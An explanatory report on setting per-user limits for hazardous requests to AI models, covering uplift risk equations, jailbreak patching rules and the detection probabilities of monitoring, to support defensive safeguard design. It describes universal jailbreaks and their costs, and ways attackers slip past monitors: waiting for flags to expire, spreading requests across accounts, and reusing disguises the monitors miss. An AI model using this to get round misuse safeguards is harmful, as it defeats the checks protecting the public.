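# Setting limits on hazardous requests per user to manage AI misuse risk

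## What a per-user limit on hazardous requests is

A per-user limit on hazardous requests caps how much dangerous help one person may ask an AI model for, or get from it, in a given period. A request counts as hazardous if a full answer would help someone along a specified path to large-scale harm, such as building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and the models mostly do. Some answers still get through, so a developer has to judge how many one person can receive before the risk is too high. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) includes a number of this kind in its risk estimate, which assumes that a would-be attacker can use only so many answers a day.

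### Why developers rely on safeguards

A model without dangerous knowledge would need no limit, but it is hard to build one without making it less useful to legitimate users. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, pointed out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the same information underlies bioweapons and their antidotes or vaccines. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns that removing all such material from the training data would severely damage a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Developers also can't count on making a finished model "unlearn" a dangerous skill, since a modest amount of further training may restore it.

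So developers mostly leave the knowledge in the model and add safeguards to stop users from getting hazardous help. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers intervene both on the model, through training, and on its deployment, through monitoring and access control. Anthropic's October 2024 plans under its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) are an example of how these safeguards can be layered. Access controls come first, followed by classifiers, which are programs that score each request and answer for danger and can block them immediately. A slower, more thorough monitor then reviews the answers, and a rapid-response procedure handles any gaps that are found. Developers also ban accounts, and some check identities, because otherwise a banned user could return under a new name within minutes.

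A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work only once, on one question, but a universal jailbreak works on most hazardous requests in a field. Universal jailbreaks make it necessary to count each user's hazardous requests, because a user who has found one can keep getting answers with little extra effort until somebody notices or the developer blocks the jailbreak.

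In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined, though for some models its experts needed more and more time to find them. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against each of four leading models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Finding a universal jailbreak cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same means would cost more than $14,000. These costs assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit, and on some models a skilled attacker found around ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The strongest safeguards have evidently improved a good deal, but failing to find a jailbreak does not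 prove that none exists. A developer planning for a year of public use would be rash to assume that its model will never give a hazardous answer.

Safeguards can also change without anyone attacking them. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, SecureBio (2026) gave models the same biology prompts on different days and found that a model's responses can vary. Most of the models it followed in October 2026 responded consistently, but a model that refuses a prompt one day may not refuse it the next.

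A developer could respond by blocking far more requests, but this would hinder legitimate users. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The number of hazardous requests counted per user depends on where the developer draws the line between hazardous and merely sensitive. SecureBio's test sorts 542 expert-written prompts into topics so dangerous that developers should restrict them, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to reach, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. A developer who counts only the most dangerous topics will see few hazardous requests per user. If the developer also counts the topics meant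 for verified researchers, a working virologist may make a dozen hazardous requests in a morning.

### The useful rate, the sufficient total and the enforcement threshold

"The number of requests" can mean any of three quantities, which an example helps to distinguish. Suppose a bakery runs a free advice line. The owner is happy to help callers with bread and biscuits, but sells wedding cakes and doesn't want the staff to coach anyone through making one. The staff turn away the wedding-cake questions they recognise, but callers disguise some, and the staff answer those. One caller, who has never baked, is determined to make a three-tier cake.

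This caller can act on perhaps four answers a day, because the layers have to bake and cool and the icing has to set. A fifth answer is of little use, because the caller does not yet know what will go wrong tomorrow. Four a day is this caller's *useful rate*. For an AI model, the useful rate is the largest number of answered hazardous requests per day that a malicious user could benefit from.

Suppose a caller who starts with nothing needs at least thirty answers to make a cake that stands up. Thirty stands for the *sufficient total*, the smallest number of answered hazardous requests that would give a malicious user dangerous help over a whole attempt. At four answers a day, the caller needs eight days to collect them, and the owner has that long to notice.

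The owner tells the staff to make a note whenever a call seems to be about a wedding cake, and to stop serving anyone who gets six notes in a month. Six notes a month is the *enforcement threshold*, the number of flagged requests in a period after which a developer warns, restricts, bans or reports a user.

Of the three numbers, only the enforcement threshold is a rule. The developer can change it at will, and it applies to every user. The useful rate and the sufficient total are estimates about attackers, so the developer can get them wrong and can revise them as evidence comes in, but can't simply choose them. Estimating the useful rate at three requests a day does not mean allowing each user three a day.

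The quantities also count different things. The useful rate and the sufficient total count *answered* requests, whether or not anyone noticed them, while the enforcement threshold counts *flagged* requests, whether or not the model answered them. A request that a classifier catches and blocks adds to the user's record but gives the user nothing, while one that goes undetected gives full help and isn't counted. A developer therefore can't safely set the enforcement threshold at the sufficient total, or even a little below it. If the bakery's staff recognise only one wedding-cake question in ten, the caller can get all thirty answers with about three notes on file, half the number that would end the calls.

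A conservative bound is a number chosen so that any error overstates the risk. For the useful rate, that ordinarily means guessing high, since a developer who assumes two useful answers a day when the true figure is four will underestimate by half the damage done by a vulnerability left open for a day. (In a formal model, a high useful rate can sometimes lower the estimated risk, depending on what else the modeller holds fixed.) For the sufficient total, it means guessing low, since a developer who believes that thirty answers are needed when twenty would do will step in too late. A cautious enforcement threshold is also low, so that the developer acts sooner. A low threshold directly affects the people who trip it, many of them harmless, whereas a pessimistic estimate affects users only indirectly, through the stricter safeguards it leads a developer to adopt.

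### What the limit is not

Nearly every online service has rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may send per minute or per day. They control load and cost, and they apply to harmless and hazardous requests alike, so someone who sends four hazardous requests a day will never reach the limit. Rate limits are also used in safety work, but for a different purpose. The Frontier Model Forum lists them, along with restricted network access and file permissions, among the ways to limit the damage a model acting on its own can do if it misbehaves.

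A per-user limit is also different from a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger protection. Developers check whether a model has reached a threshold with capability evaluations, which test what the model can do in a dangerous field, usually with safeguards off. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and must have safeguards before release, while one with Critical capability could create new routes. Companies are still using and revising these thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed early evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its Astra model might have reached the Critical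 level for cyberattacks.

A capability threshold determines whether a model needs safeguards. The question of a per-user limit arises only once safeguards are in place and the developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Below the threshold, the question hardly makes sense. If a model cannot give dangerous help however many questions it answers, there is no number of answers that would be enough to cause harm, and the developer can argue for release on the model's inability alone.

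### Where the question was posed

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2025, recommends five steps for judging safeguards. First, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, and preferably against whom. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use: system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model; access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from using the model; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two kinds working over time. Next, it gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough, for instance by paying outsiders to attack them. It also plans to test them again at regular intervals. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify going ahead.

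These steps leave open how effective safeguards need to be. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the questions of how to measure the strength of safeguards and what threshold on that measure corresponds to a given level of risk. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, still found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It adds that current evaluations look mainly at the model and leave gaps around access controls and monitoring after release. Those gaps include much of what an enforcement threshold depends on.

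Clymer and colleagues offer one way to answer the institute's questions. They write an example safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In the example, a hypothetical developer's testers attack the safeguards and record how long they take to get a given number of hazardous requests answered. The developer then works out how much that delay would deter a real attacker.

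The assumed attacker is a novice actor, meaning someone who works alone, has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and puts more than two weeks into the attempt. Company policies define a novice slightly differently. The version of OpenAI's policy that METR quotes describes someone with "a basic relevant technical background", and the version of Anthropic's, since replaced, gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. Someone with that background would presumably have fewer questions to ask than a complete beginner, so an estimate of the sufficient total based on a beginner may be too high, and therefore unsafe, for them.

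To estimate risk from the testers' results, the developer has to know how many answers the novice wants in a day. Clymer and colleagues assume that this number is fixed and that answers beyond it bring no real benefit. In a footnote, they say the number should come from threat modelling (working out who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help), capability evaluations, and uplift studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who do not. It should also be an upper bound along the whole path to harm, so that the argument stays conservative.

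One example of such a limit is three requests a day, from a safety case for a hypothetical developer. The developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours to close any jailbreak it has found. In that time, a real attacker with a universal jailbreak could use only a few answers, whereas a tester with prepared requests could get through all of them. So during testing the developer also repairs the safeguards after every three answered requests, if that comes sooner. The limit is three because experts judge that a novice couldn't benefit from more in a day. These experts are part of the imaginary safety case, so the figure is an illustration and isn't based on a study. Using this figure also means assuming that attackers can't usefully stockpile answers. An attacker who could foresee next month's questions would gain by asking them all at once, before the jailbreak was closed, and three a day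 would then be far too low an estimate of how many answers they could use.

Three useful answers a day for two weeks comes to 42, but Clymer and colleagues do not treat this or any other total as enough to make a user dangerous. In their model, the chance of success rises with the time invested, and no single answer turns a harmless user into a dangerous one. Anyone who wants such a total has to decide what chance of success counts as dangerous. Clymer and colleagues do suggest a way to make the daily figure less conservative: an attacker may need fewer answers per day at some stages of an attempt, and a developer willing to do more threat modelling could use a lower rate for those stages.

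The approach is weak against some harms. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to sustain where a few requests can cause significant harm, or where the harm follows within days. If two answers are enough, a rule that acts on the sixth flagged request comes too late, and preventing the harm depends almost entirely on refusing each request as it arrives.

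## How the number enters a formal model of risk

The useful rate is one input to Clymer and colleagues' "uplift model", a set of four equations that turns the testers' results into an estimate of harm per year. A developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below a limit it set beforehand. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the uplift model as the link between how safeguards perform in tests and how much risk remains.

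### The equations

Uplift here means the harm expected each year with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm expected with no assistant. The subtraction excludes harm that would occur anyway, since some people would attempt an attack with textbooks and a search engine, and a few might succeed. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift similarly, as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

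Both terms of the subtraction need the same ingredients. The number of attempts expected per year is *a*, and the damage expected from a successful one is *D*. The chance of success depends on how long the attacker keeps going. Some novices give up after three weeks and others persist for a year, so threat-modelling experts estimate a distribution, f_T(t), for the time *T* that attackers invest. They also estimate a success curve, p(t), which gives the chance of success for somebody who has invested time t. Weighting the curve by the share of attackers who stop at each point gives an average chance of success, and multiplying that by a and D gives the expected yearly harm:

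R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The curve has three versions: p_none for novices without the assistant, p_pre for novices whose assistant answers everything, and p_post for novices who have to get around its safeguards. Experts estimate p_none and p_pre, using capability evaluations for p_pre, and then calculate p_post from p_pre.

The paper's printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses p_pre, but under the paper's own definitions it should use p_none. This must be a mistake, because safeguards in this model can only slow an attacker down. That means p_post never exceeds p_pre, so the uplift calculated from the printed formula would be zero or less however weak the safeguards were. Replacing p_pre with p_none makes the formula match the surrounding text.

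Two more quantities connect p_pre to p_post. *Q* is the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per unit of time when the assistant refuses nothing. *E(r)* is the total time it takes to get round the safeguards for r requests, which the developer learns by paying testers to try. The link between the curves is:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

On the right-hand side, p_pre gives a novice's chance of success after r/Q days of work, the time it takes to make r requests at a rate of Q per day. On the left-hand side, the same novice faces safeguards, makes the same requests, does the same work and reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) later. The safeguards therefore stretch the success curve to the right, and because attackers give up at various points, fewer of them get far enough to be dangerous.

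Q is the useful rate, one of the three quantities distinguished earlier. The enforcement threshold enters the model only through E(r), because a banned user loses time getting a new account. If a ban comes after every twelve answers and takes six hours to get around, it adds an average of half an hour per answer. The sufficient total doesn't appear in the equations. Measures outside the assistant, such as hardening a power grid against attack, don't change E(r) but reduce D or lower the success curves.

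### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions behind the equations. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution:

1. A novice succeeds only by spending at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, evenly spaced.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
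5. Novices facing safeguards make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without them, and merely spend longer.
6. Novices aim to have a fixed number of requests answered per day, and don't benefit meaningfully from more.

Research on cyberattacks is evidence against assuming that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects only time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine different attacks, each with four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems then available raised the estimated risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. A model with a fixed a and D would therefore leave out the harm added by an assistant that leads more people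 to try or lets them hit bigger targets. The nine experts who supplied estimates for one of the models disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

A modeller can allow for this by giving a and D one value with the assistant and another without it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do this in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They too multiply attempts, chance of success and harm, and subtract a baseline without AI, but they let all three change when AI is available. Their cyber calculation raises the number of attacks and, for some kinds of attack, the chance of success. They tried the same structure on biological weapons and found too little evidence to support any number. A developer who fills in a and D for biological attacks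 is therefore relying largely on expert judgement, even if the result looks precise.

Assuming that attempts are independent is a fairly minor concern, because the average over many attempts is the same whether or not they tend to succeed together. The assumption does matter if one attacker's discovery helps the others, for instance when somebody posts a jailbreak online.

The assumption that novices keep asking the same questions is doubtful, and this affects the useful rate. A caller to the bakery who had to spend two hours disguising every question would soon stop asking about the ribbon's colour. Real attackers facing safeguards would presumably drop their least important questions too, and so get more out of each hour of evasion than the equation implies.

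The last assumption combines two claims. One is that the number of requests stays the same from day to day, which a modeller could relax by letting the rate vary over the attempt. The other, that extra answers bring no real benefit, is harder to drop. If it is false, attackers can stockpile answers, and a daily rate is a poor measure of how much those answers help them.

Anthropic faced this problem in its February 2026 risk report. It expects that a non-expert would need guidance over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, which fits the idea of a daily rate. But it says it is unsure whether someone could draw up a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely than sustained use, and says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if it were true.

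### What a higher rate does to the estimate

A worked example with invented figures shows how the useful rate affects the result. Clymer and colleagues do not draw the example's conclusions, but their equation implies them.

Suppose a novice works eight hours a day and needs two hours to get around the safeguards for each answered request. With an unrestricted assistant, one day of work brings one day of progress. At a useful rate of three requests per day of progress, the same progress takes eight hours of work and six of evasion, or 1.75 working days. At a rate of ten, it takes eight hours of work and twenty of evasion, or 3.5 working days. If the novice gives up after 140 days, a rate of three allows 80 days' worth of unrestricted progress, and a rate of ten allows 40.

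To turn progress into risk, suppose that an attempt with an unrestricted assistant has a 1% chance of success after 40 days and a 4% chance after 80, and that an attempt without any assistant has a 0.5% chance after 140 days. Suppose also that there are five attempts a year, each lasting 140 days, and that each successful attempt does $1 billion of damage.

| | Q = 3 | Q = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Working days needed per day of progress | 1.75 | 3.5 |
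| Days of progress in a 140-day attempt | 80 | 40 |
| Requests answered in that time | 240 | 400 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 1% |
| Expected harm per year | $200 million | $50 million |
| Expected harm per year without the assistant | $25 million | $25 million |
| Uplift | $175 million | $25 million |

A developer with a limit of $100 million a year would hold the assistant back if it estimated the useful rate at three, but release it if it estimated the rate at ten, so a higher estimate of what an attacker can use lowers the estimated risk. Clymer and colleagues advise using an upper bound for the assumption behind this equation, but with p_pre held fixed, an upper bound on Q understates the risk.

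If p_pre stays the same, a day with an unrestricted assistant brings the same progress however many questions the novice asks, so each answer accounts for less progress when the novice asks more. At three questions a day, each answer corresponds to two hours and forty minutes of progress, but at ten a day it corresponds to only forty-eight minutes. Evading the safeguards takes two hours per answer in both cases. The novice who asks ten questions a day gets more answers over the whole attempt but makes less progress, because most of the time is spent evading safeguards for answers that each contribute little.

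The arithmetic gives absurd results at higher request rates. At thirty requests a day, a 140-day attempt yields only about sixteen days of progress, and the chance of success could easily fall below what the novice would have had with no assistant. The calculated uplift would then be negative, but a real attacker would stop using an assistant that slowed them down. A modeller can rule out this result by never letting p_post fall below p_none, but that removes only the most extreme error. It would not change the table's result for ten requests a day, where the chance of success is still twice what it would be without the assistant.

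The effect also depends on the shape of E(r). In the example, the novice spends time on evasion for every request. If the novice instead spends twenty days finding a universal jailbreak and no time on evasion after that, 120 days remain for unhindered work whether the useful rate is three or ten, and the choice of Q makes no difference. The choice of Q matters most when safeguards are good enough to make each new answer time-consuming to obtain, which is also when a developer most wants to rely on the risk model.

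### Should the curve rise too?

Someone defending the upper bound might reply that Q and p_pre are linked. If an attacker can use ten answers a day, the assistant must be more helpful to them than to an attacker who can use only three, so the experts should draw a steeper p_pre. Raising the rate while holding the curve fixed would then be artificial.

The reply is right about what happens when the true rate is higher. If each answer is worth the same amount whatever the rate, the risk depends on how many answers the novice gets. The novice in the example gets 400 at the higher rate and 240 at the lower one, so the risk goes up. In less extreme cases, the change in risk depends on how much steeper the curve becomes. Going from three requests a day to ten halves the days of unhindered progress from 80 to 40, so the estimated risk stays the same only if the unrestricted assistant now gets novices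 through the project twice as fast. If the extra questions make them only 50% faster, the estimate still falls.

But suppose the best estimate is three and the developer writes down ten as a conservative bound. Under the sixth assumption, the seven extra requests give novices no meaningful benefit, so there is no reason to draw a steeper curve. The model's estimate then drops only because the developer was cautious.

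If a developer bases p_pre on a trial in which people used an unrestricted assistant, it should also use the number of questions per day recorded in that trial, because both results describe the same people. If the developer later changes the rate without estimating how successful those people would have been at the new rate, the two values no longer match. A developer who has no such trial can run the calculation at several rates and use the one that gives the highest risk. That may be the lowest plausible rate, or the highest plausible rate if the curve is redrawn for each one.

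### The patching rule

A high number is cautious in one part of the safety case, the rule for closing jailbreaks during testing. As described earlier, the developer closes known jailbreaks every 24 hours or after a set number of answered requests, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues call that number *N*, the most requests a user might benefit from in 24 hours, and set it to three in their example.

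If N is too low, the testers lose their jailbreaks sooner than real attackers would, and the test overstates how long evasion takes. Suppose a new jailbreak takes six hours to find. If testers lose it after three answers, each answer takes them two hours. If real attackers could get ten answers before the patch, each answer would take them thirty-six minutes, and the developer has overstated the time more than threefold. A high N avoids this mistake, so the advice to choose an upper bound is sound here.

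Q and N are easy to confuse because both describe how many answers an attacker can use in a day. Q is the rate at which a novice asks questions without restrictions, and is used to convert a number of requests into days of progress. N is an upper limit that determines how long a jailbreak keeps working in the test. The written safety case gives a figure only for N, but a developer with one estimate of the useful rate would naturally use it for both.

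In a simple case, using the same number for Q and N makes its value irrelevant. Suppose every jailbreak takes six hours to find and lasts for exactly N answers. Whether Q and N are both three or both ten, one jailbreak supplies all the answers needed for a day of progress. Including the six hours spent finding the jailbreak, that day of progress takes fourteen hours, so the 140-day attempt yields 80 days of progress. Raising N makes the estimate more cautious, but mistakenly raising Q along with it cancels the gain. Real jailbreaks vary in how long they take to find and how many answers they last for, so the two effects won't cancel exactly, but they will still act in opposite directions. A developer would do better to estimate the two separately, choosing a high figure for N and setting Q to the rate that matches the success curve.

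Whatever value the developer gives N, it will overestimate the effort evasion takes if its test closes jailbreaks that would go unnoticed in deployment. Testers submit their answers for grading, so the developer knows when one of them has succeeded. In deployment, it learns of a jailbreak when a classifier flags it, someone publishes it or a researcher reports it for a reward. An attacker who finds a jailbreak that classifiers miss and tells nobody may keep using it for months.

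Patching is also hard to measure when safeguards are strong, because testers seldom find a jailbreak to patch. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer make several variations of each jailbreak found and give them to different testers. This shows how well the patches work against a range of attackers, whereas a result based on a single discovery would depend largely on luck.

### When a universal jailbreak appears

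The equations describe safeguards that work about as well next month as they do today. To see what happens if the safeguards suddenly fail, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment many times. In each run, novices start their attempts on random dates. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears that the developer can't block, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. The simulation tracks how the expected harm per year changes afterwards.

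After a jailbreak appears, the risk climbs over weeks or months as the older attempts end, and then levels off. The rise is gradual because attackers who are partway through keep only the progress they have already made. In the earlier example, with a useful rate of three, a novice 70 days into an attempt has made 40 days of progress. If the jailbreak appears that day, the remaining 70 days count in full, and the attempt ends with 110 days of progress instead of 80. A novice who was about to give up gains almost nothing. Only those who begin after the jailbreak get the full 140 days.

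With Clymer and colleagues' example settings, the risk exceeds the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to fix a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. That is soon enough, with two months to spare. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary and say that developers should in practice respond as fast as they can.

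The useful rate affects this result too. A developer who overestimates Q, with the curve held fixed, will think attackers had made little progress before the jailbreak. At ten requests a day, the novice 70 days in would have only 20 days of progress, and would finish with 90. The estimated risk then starts lower and takes longer to reach the limit, so the developer believes it has more time than it does.

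The pseudo-code that Clymer and colleagues give for the simulation appears to contain an error. It correctly finds the point on the unrestricted curve that matches a novice's progress so far and reads off the chance of success from there onwards, but it then adds the earlier chance of success a second time. A novice with a 1% chance would rise to 2% as soon as the jailbreak appeared, before asking any questions. This overstates the risk, so if the program behind the published result contains the same error, the true delay is somewhat longer than three months.

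Two simplifications work in the opposite direction. Clymer and colleagues assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start, but a jailbreak that made the news might well attract people who had never considered an attack. The pseudo-code also has no step in which the developer closes the jailbreak, so the simulation leaves out what attackers do with answers they already have. At three answers a day, a novice could collect about ninety in the month the developer is allowed for a response. Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need dozens. If a month is long enough to get the necessary answers, the developer is relying on the novice to need more help later, when something goes wrong in the work.

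Whether a month is realistic depends on the developer. Anthropic's February report sets no fixed response time and says the timetable depends on how widely known a jailbreak is, how well it works, what a fix would require and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users. Four months later the company had to act quickly. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic released the model on 9 June and suspended access for everyone on 12 June, after the US government learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of the model's cyber safeguards and imposed export controls. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access on 1 July.

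So a developer can cut off access within days and repair a specific fault in under three weeks. But a government order prompted the suspension, not an estimate of risk crossing a limit. The fault was also mild, since Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. A universal jailbreak would presumably take longer to fix. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already being used to cripple a power grid, Anthropic now proposes to start deploying initial countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity.

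### Harms that happen quickly

A one-month response is too slow to help when a jailbreak is already being used to cripple a power grid. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open question. They are hard to fit into the equations because the definition of an attempt excludes anything shorter than two weeks. The distribution of time invested therefore gives no weight to a three-day attack, which adds nothing to the estimate however likely it is to succeed.

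Removing the two-week minimum wouldn't help much. The safeguards in this model work by using up attackers' time, and a short attack requires few answers. If an attacker needs only two answers and each takes two hours to get, the safeguards add four hours. Few people determined enough to attempt mass harm would give up over that. The three-month delay in the simulation would also disappear. It exists because attempts last for months, and if they lasted three days, the risk would reach its new level within about three days of the jailbreak.

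Cyberattacks pose a further difficulty because a request may no longer be a sensible unit. In the biological case, a person has to read each answer and then do something slow with it, which keeps the useful rate low. One of OpenAI's criteria for High cyber capability, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, is that a model can automate operations from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. With a single request, a user could have such a model do work that would otherwise have taken hundreds of questions. The useful rate might then be one request a day or lower, but it would not measure how much harm the user could do.

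## The probability of catching a user in time

In Clymer and colleagues' model, safeguards work by using up an attacker's time. Safeguards can also end an attempt outright if the developer notices the attacker and bans or reports them. In January 2024, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research published *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by Ryan Greenblatt with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. It estimates how good a developer has to be at noticing attackers. An attacker who needs many answers risks being caught with every request, so monitors can miss most hazardous requests and still catch nearly every attacker.

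Greenblatt imagines a separate version of a model for biology, open only to people who have proved their identity, for instance with a passport. AI monitors score every request and answer for signs of bioterrorism, and human experts read the most suspicious 0.1%. Since almost all requests are innocent, the monitors' false-positive rate, the share of innocent requests they flag, is also about 0.1%. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the developer permanently bans the user and refers them to the FBI.

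Suppose an attack takes 100 requests and the monitors flag each hazardous request with a probability of only 5%. The attacker has a 95% chance of getting any one request past the monitors, but only a 0.6% chance of getting all 100 past them, so the developer catches 99.4% of attackers.

OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company says it is less worried about a single response getting past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting.

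### The formula and what it demands

If the monitors flag each hazardous request with probability d, and an attacker has to make n of them, the chance of at least one flag is:

P = 1 − (1 − d)^n

A developer who has chosen a value for P can solve for the detection rate it needs:

d = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

To catch 99% of attackers, the monitors must flag each hazardous request with a probability of 4.5% if harm takes 100 requests, 14% if it takes 30, 37% if it takes 10, 78% if it takes 3, and 99% if it takes only one. If the monitors flagged each request with a probability of 5%, the developer would catch 79% of attackers who needed 30 requests and 40% of those who needed 10. Greenblatt doubts that 30 or fewer requests would help a bioterrorist much, but concedes that the plan may depend on this being true.

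Monitors give each request a score. A developer can raise d by flagging requests at a lower score, but this also flags more innocent people. The 5% in the example is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a developer who needs 37% may have to accept many more false flags.

The n in the formula is the number of requests sent, whereas the sufficient total is the number answered. An attacker who needs 30 answers has to send about 60 requests if the model refuses half of them. This lowers the detection rate needed from 14% to 7%, if the monitors also check refused requests. Failed jailbreaks also give the monitors something to flag, although an attacker can avoid this by practising on another developer's model. A universal jailbreak removes most of the benefit from refusals, because the model then answers nearly every request.

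For an AI agent that carries out a long task after a single request, n = 1 would be too pessimistic if the monitors check every action the agent takes, because each action is another chance to catch the user. However, the whole task may be over in an hour.

### Waiting for more than one flag

Greenblatt's plan can act on a single flag because a person reads the flagged request before anyone is banned. A developer that bans accounts automatically would normally wait for several. The chance that an attacker makes n hazardous requests and collects fewer than k flags is the lower tail of a binomial distribution:

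P(fewer than k flags) = Σ C(n, i) × d^i × (1 − d)^(n − i), for i from 0 to k − 1

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n requests the monitors flag. On average, the k-th flag comes at request k/d.

At the bakery, staff recognise one wedding-cake question in ten, so the sixth note comes on average at question 60. If the owner waits for the sixth note before acting, she has only a 7% chance of stopping a caller who needs 30 answers. Acting on the first note would raise that to 96%.

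Waiting for the third flag also raises the detection rate needed to catch 99% of attackers. The required rate rises from 14% to 25% if harm takes 30 requests, and from 37% to 61% if harm takes 10. If harm takes 3 requests, the monitors have to flag all three, which requires a detection rate of 99.7%.

Enforcement thresholds usually count flags within a period, so a patient attacker can wait for old flags to expire. At 5% detection and a threshold of three flags a month, a developer catches 88% of attackers who make 100 requests in one month, but about 11% of those who make ten a month for ten months. Slowing down doesn't help against a rule that acts on the first flag, since each request carries the same risk whenever the attacker makes it. Spreading requests over several accounts has a similar effect to spreading them over months. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model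 Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that monitors checking one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns that used many accounts to copy a model.

### False flags on innocent users

The same arithmetic applies to innocent users, with the false-positive rate in place of d. A biologist who sends 1,000 requests a month at a false-positive rate of 0.1% will get one flag a month on average. The chance of three or more flags in a given month is about 8%. Over a year, the biologist has a 63% chance of at least one month with three or more.

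The table compares this biologist with an attacker who makes 100 hazardous requests in a month, each with a 5% chance of a flag.

| Flags before the developer acts | Attacker's average number of requests by then | Chance that the attacker makes all 100 requests with fewer flags | Chance that the biologist reaches the threshold in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 2 | 40 | 3.7% | 26% |
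| 3 | 60 | 12% | 8% |
| 5 | 100 | 44% | 0.4% |

None of these thresholds works well as an automatic ban. The monitors are fifty times more likely to flag one of the attacker's requests than one of the biologist's, but the biologist sends ten times as many, so the attacker expects only five times as many flags. Biologists also far outnumber attackers. If 10,000 biologists use the model like this, the monitors produce about 10,000 false flags a month, and a lone attacker adds five. Even a high threshold flags some innocent people when the population is large. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical paper on mass screening, considers a system that checks people against 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15, three times the number an innocent person would match by chance on average. In a city of a million innocent people, it still flags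 about 226.

Greenblatt's plan therefore depends on human reviewers, who can dismiss a false flag before it harms the user. The plan also separates blocking a request from sending it to a reviewer. For example, a developer might block or divert the most suspicious 2% of requests but have people read only the top 0.2%.

The distinction matters because current safeguards interrupt innocent users much more often than once in a thousand requests. OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, the system allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests. If real traffic resembled the test and every refusal counted as a flag, the biologist would receive 47 flags a month. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's June 2026 release, estimates that about 5% of a user's ordinary queries are interrupted and expresses hope that Anthropic will eventually reach 0.1%.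 Developers can tolerate rates near 5% when blocking requests, but not when counting strikes against an account.

False flags are also unevenly distributed. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports a test of a detector on AI agents, not human users, that flagged about 5% of harmless steps. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one, but only 59% did, because the flags clustered in the same episodes. If biologists' flags cluster too, fewer biologists will be flagged, but those who are will be flagged many times. A hundred biologists can expect a hundred false flags a month in total. If all of these fall on two people who study dangerous viruses, each gets fifty, and both will reach any sensible threshold. A developer therefore has to measure how often accounts reach the threshold, because this can't be calculated from the rate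 per request.

### When one jailbreak works every time

Clustering is a bigger problem on the attacker's side. The formula treats each request as independent, but an attacker who finds a disguise that the monitors miss will use it again.

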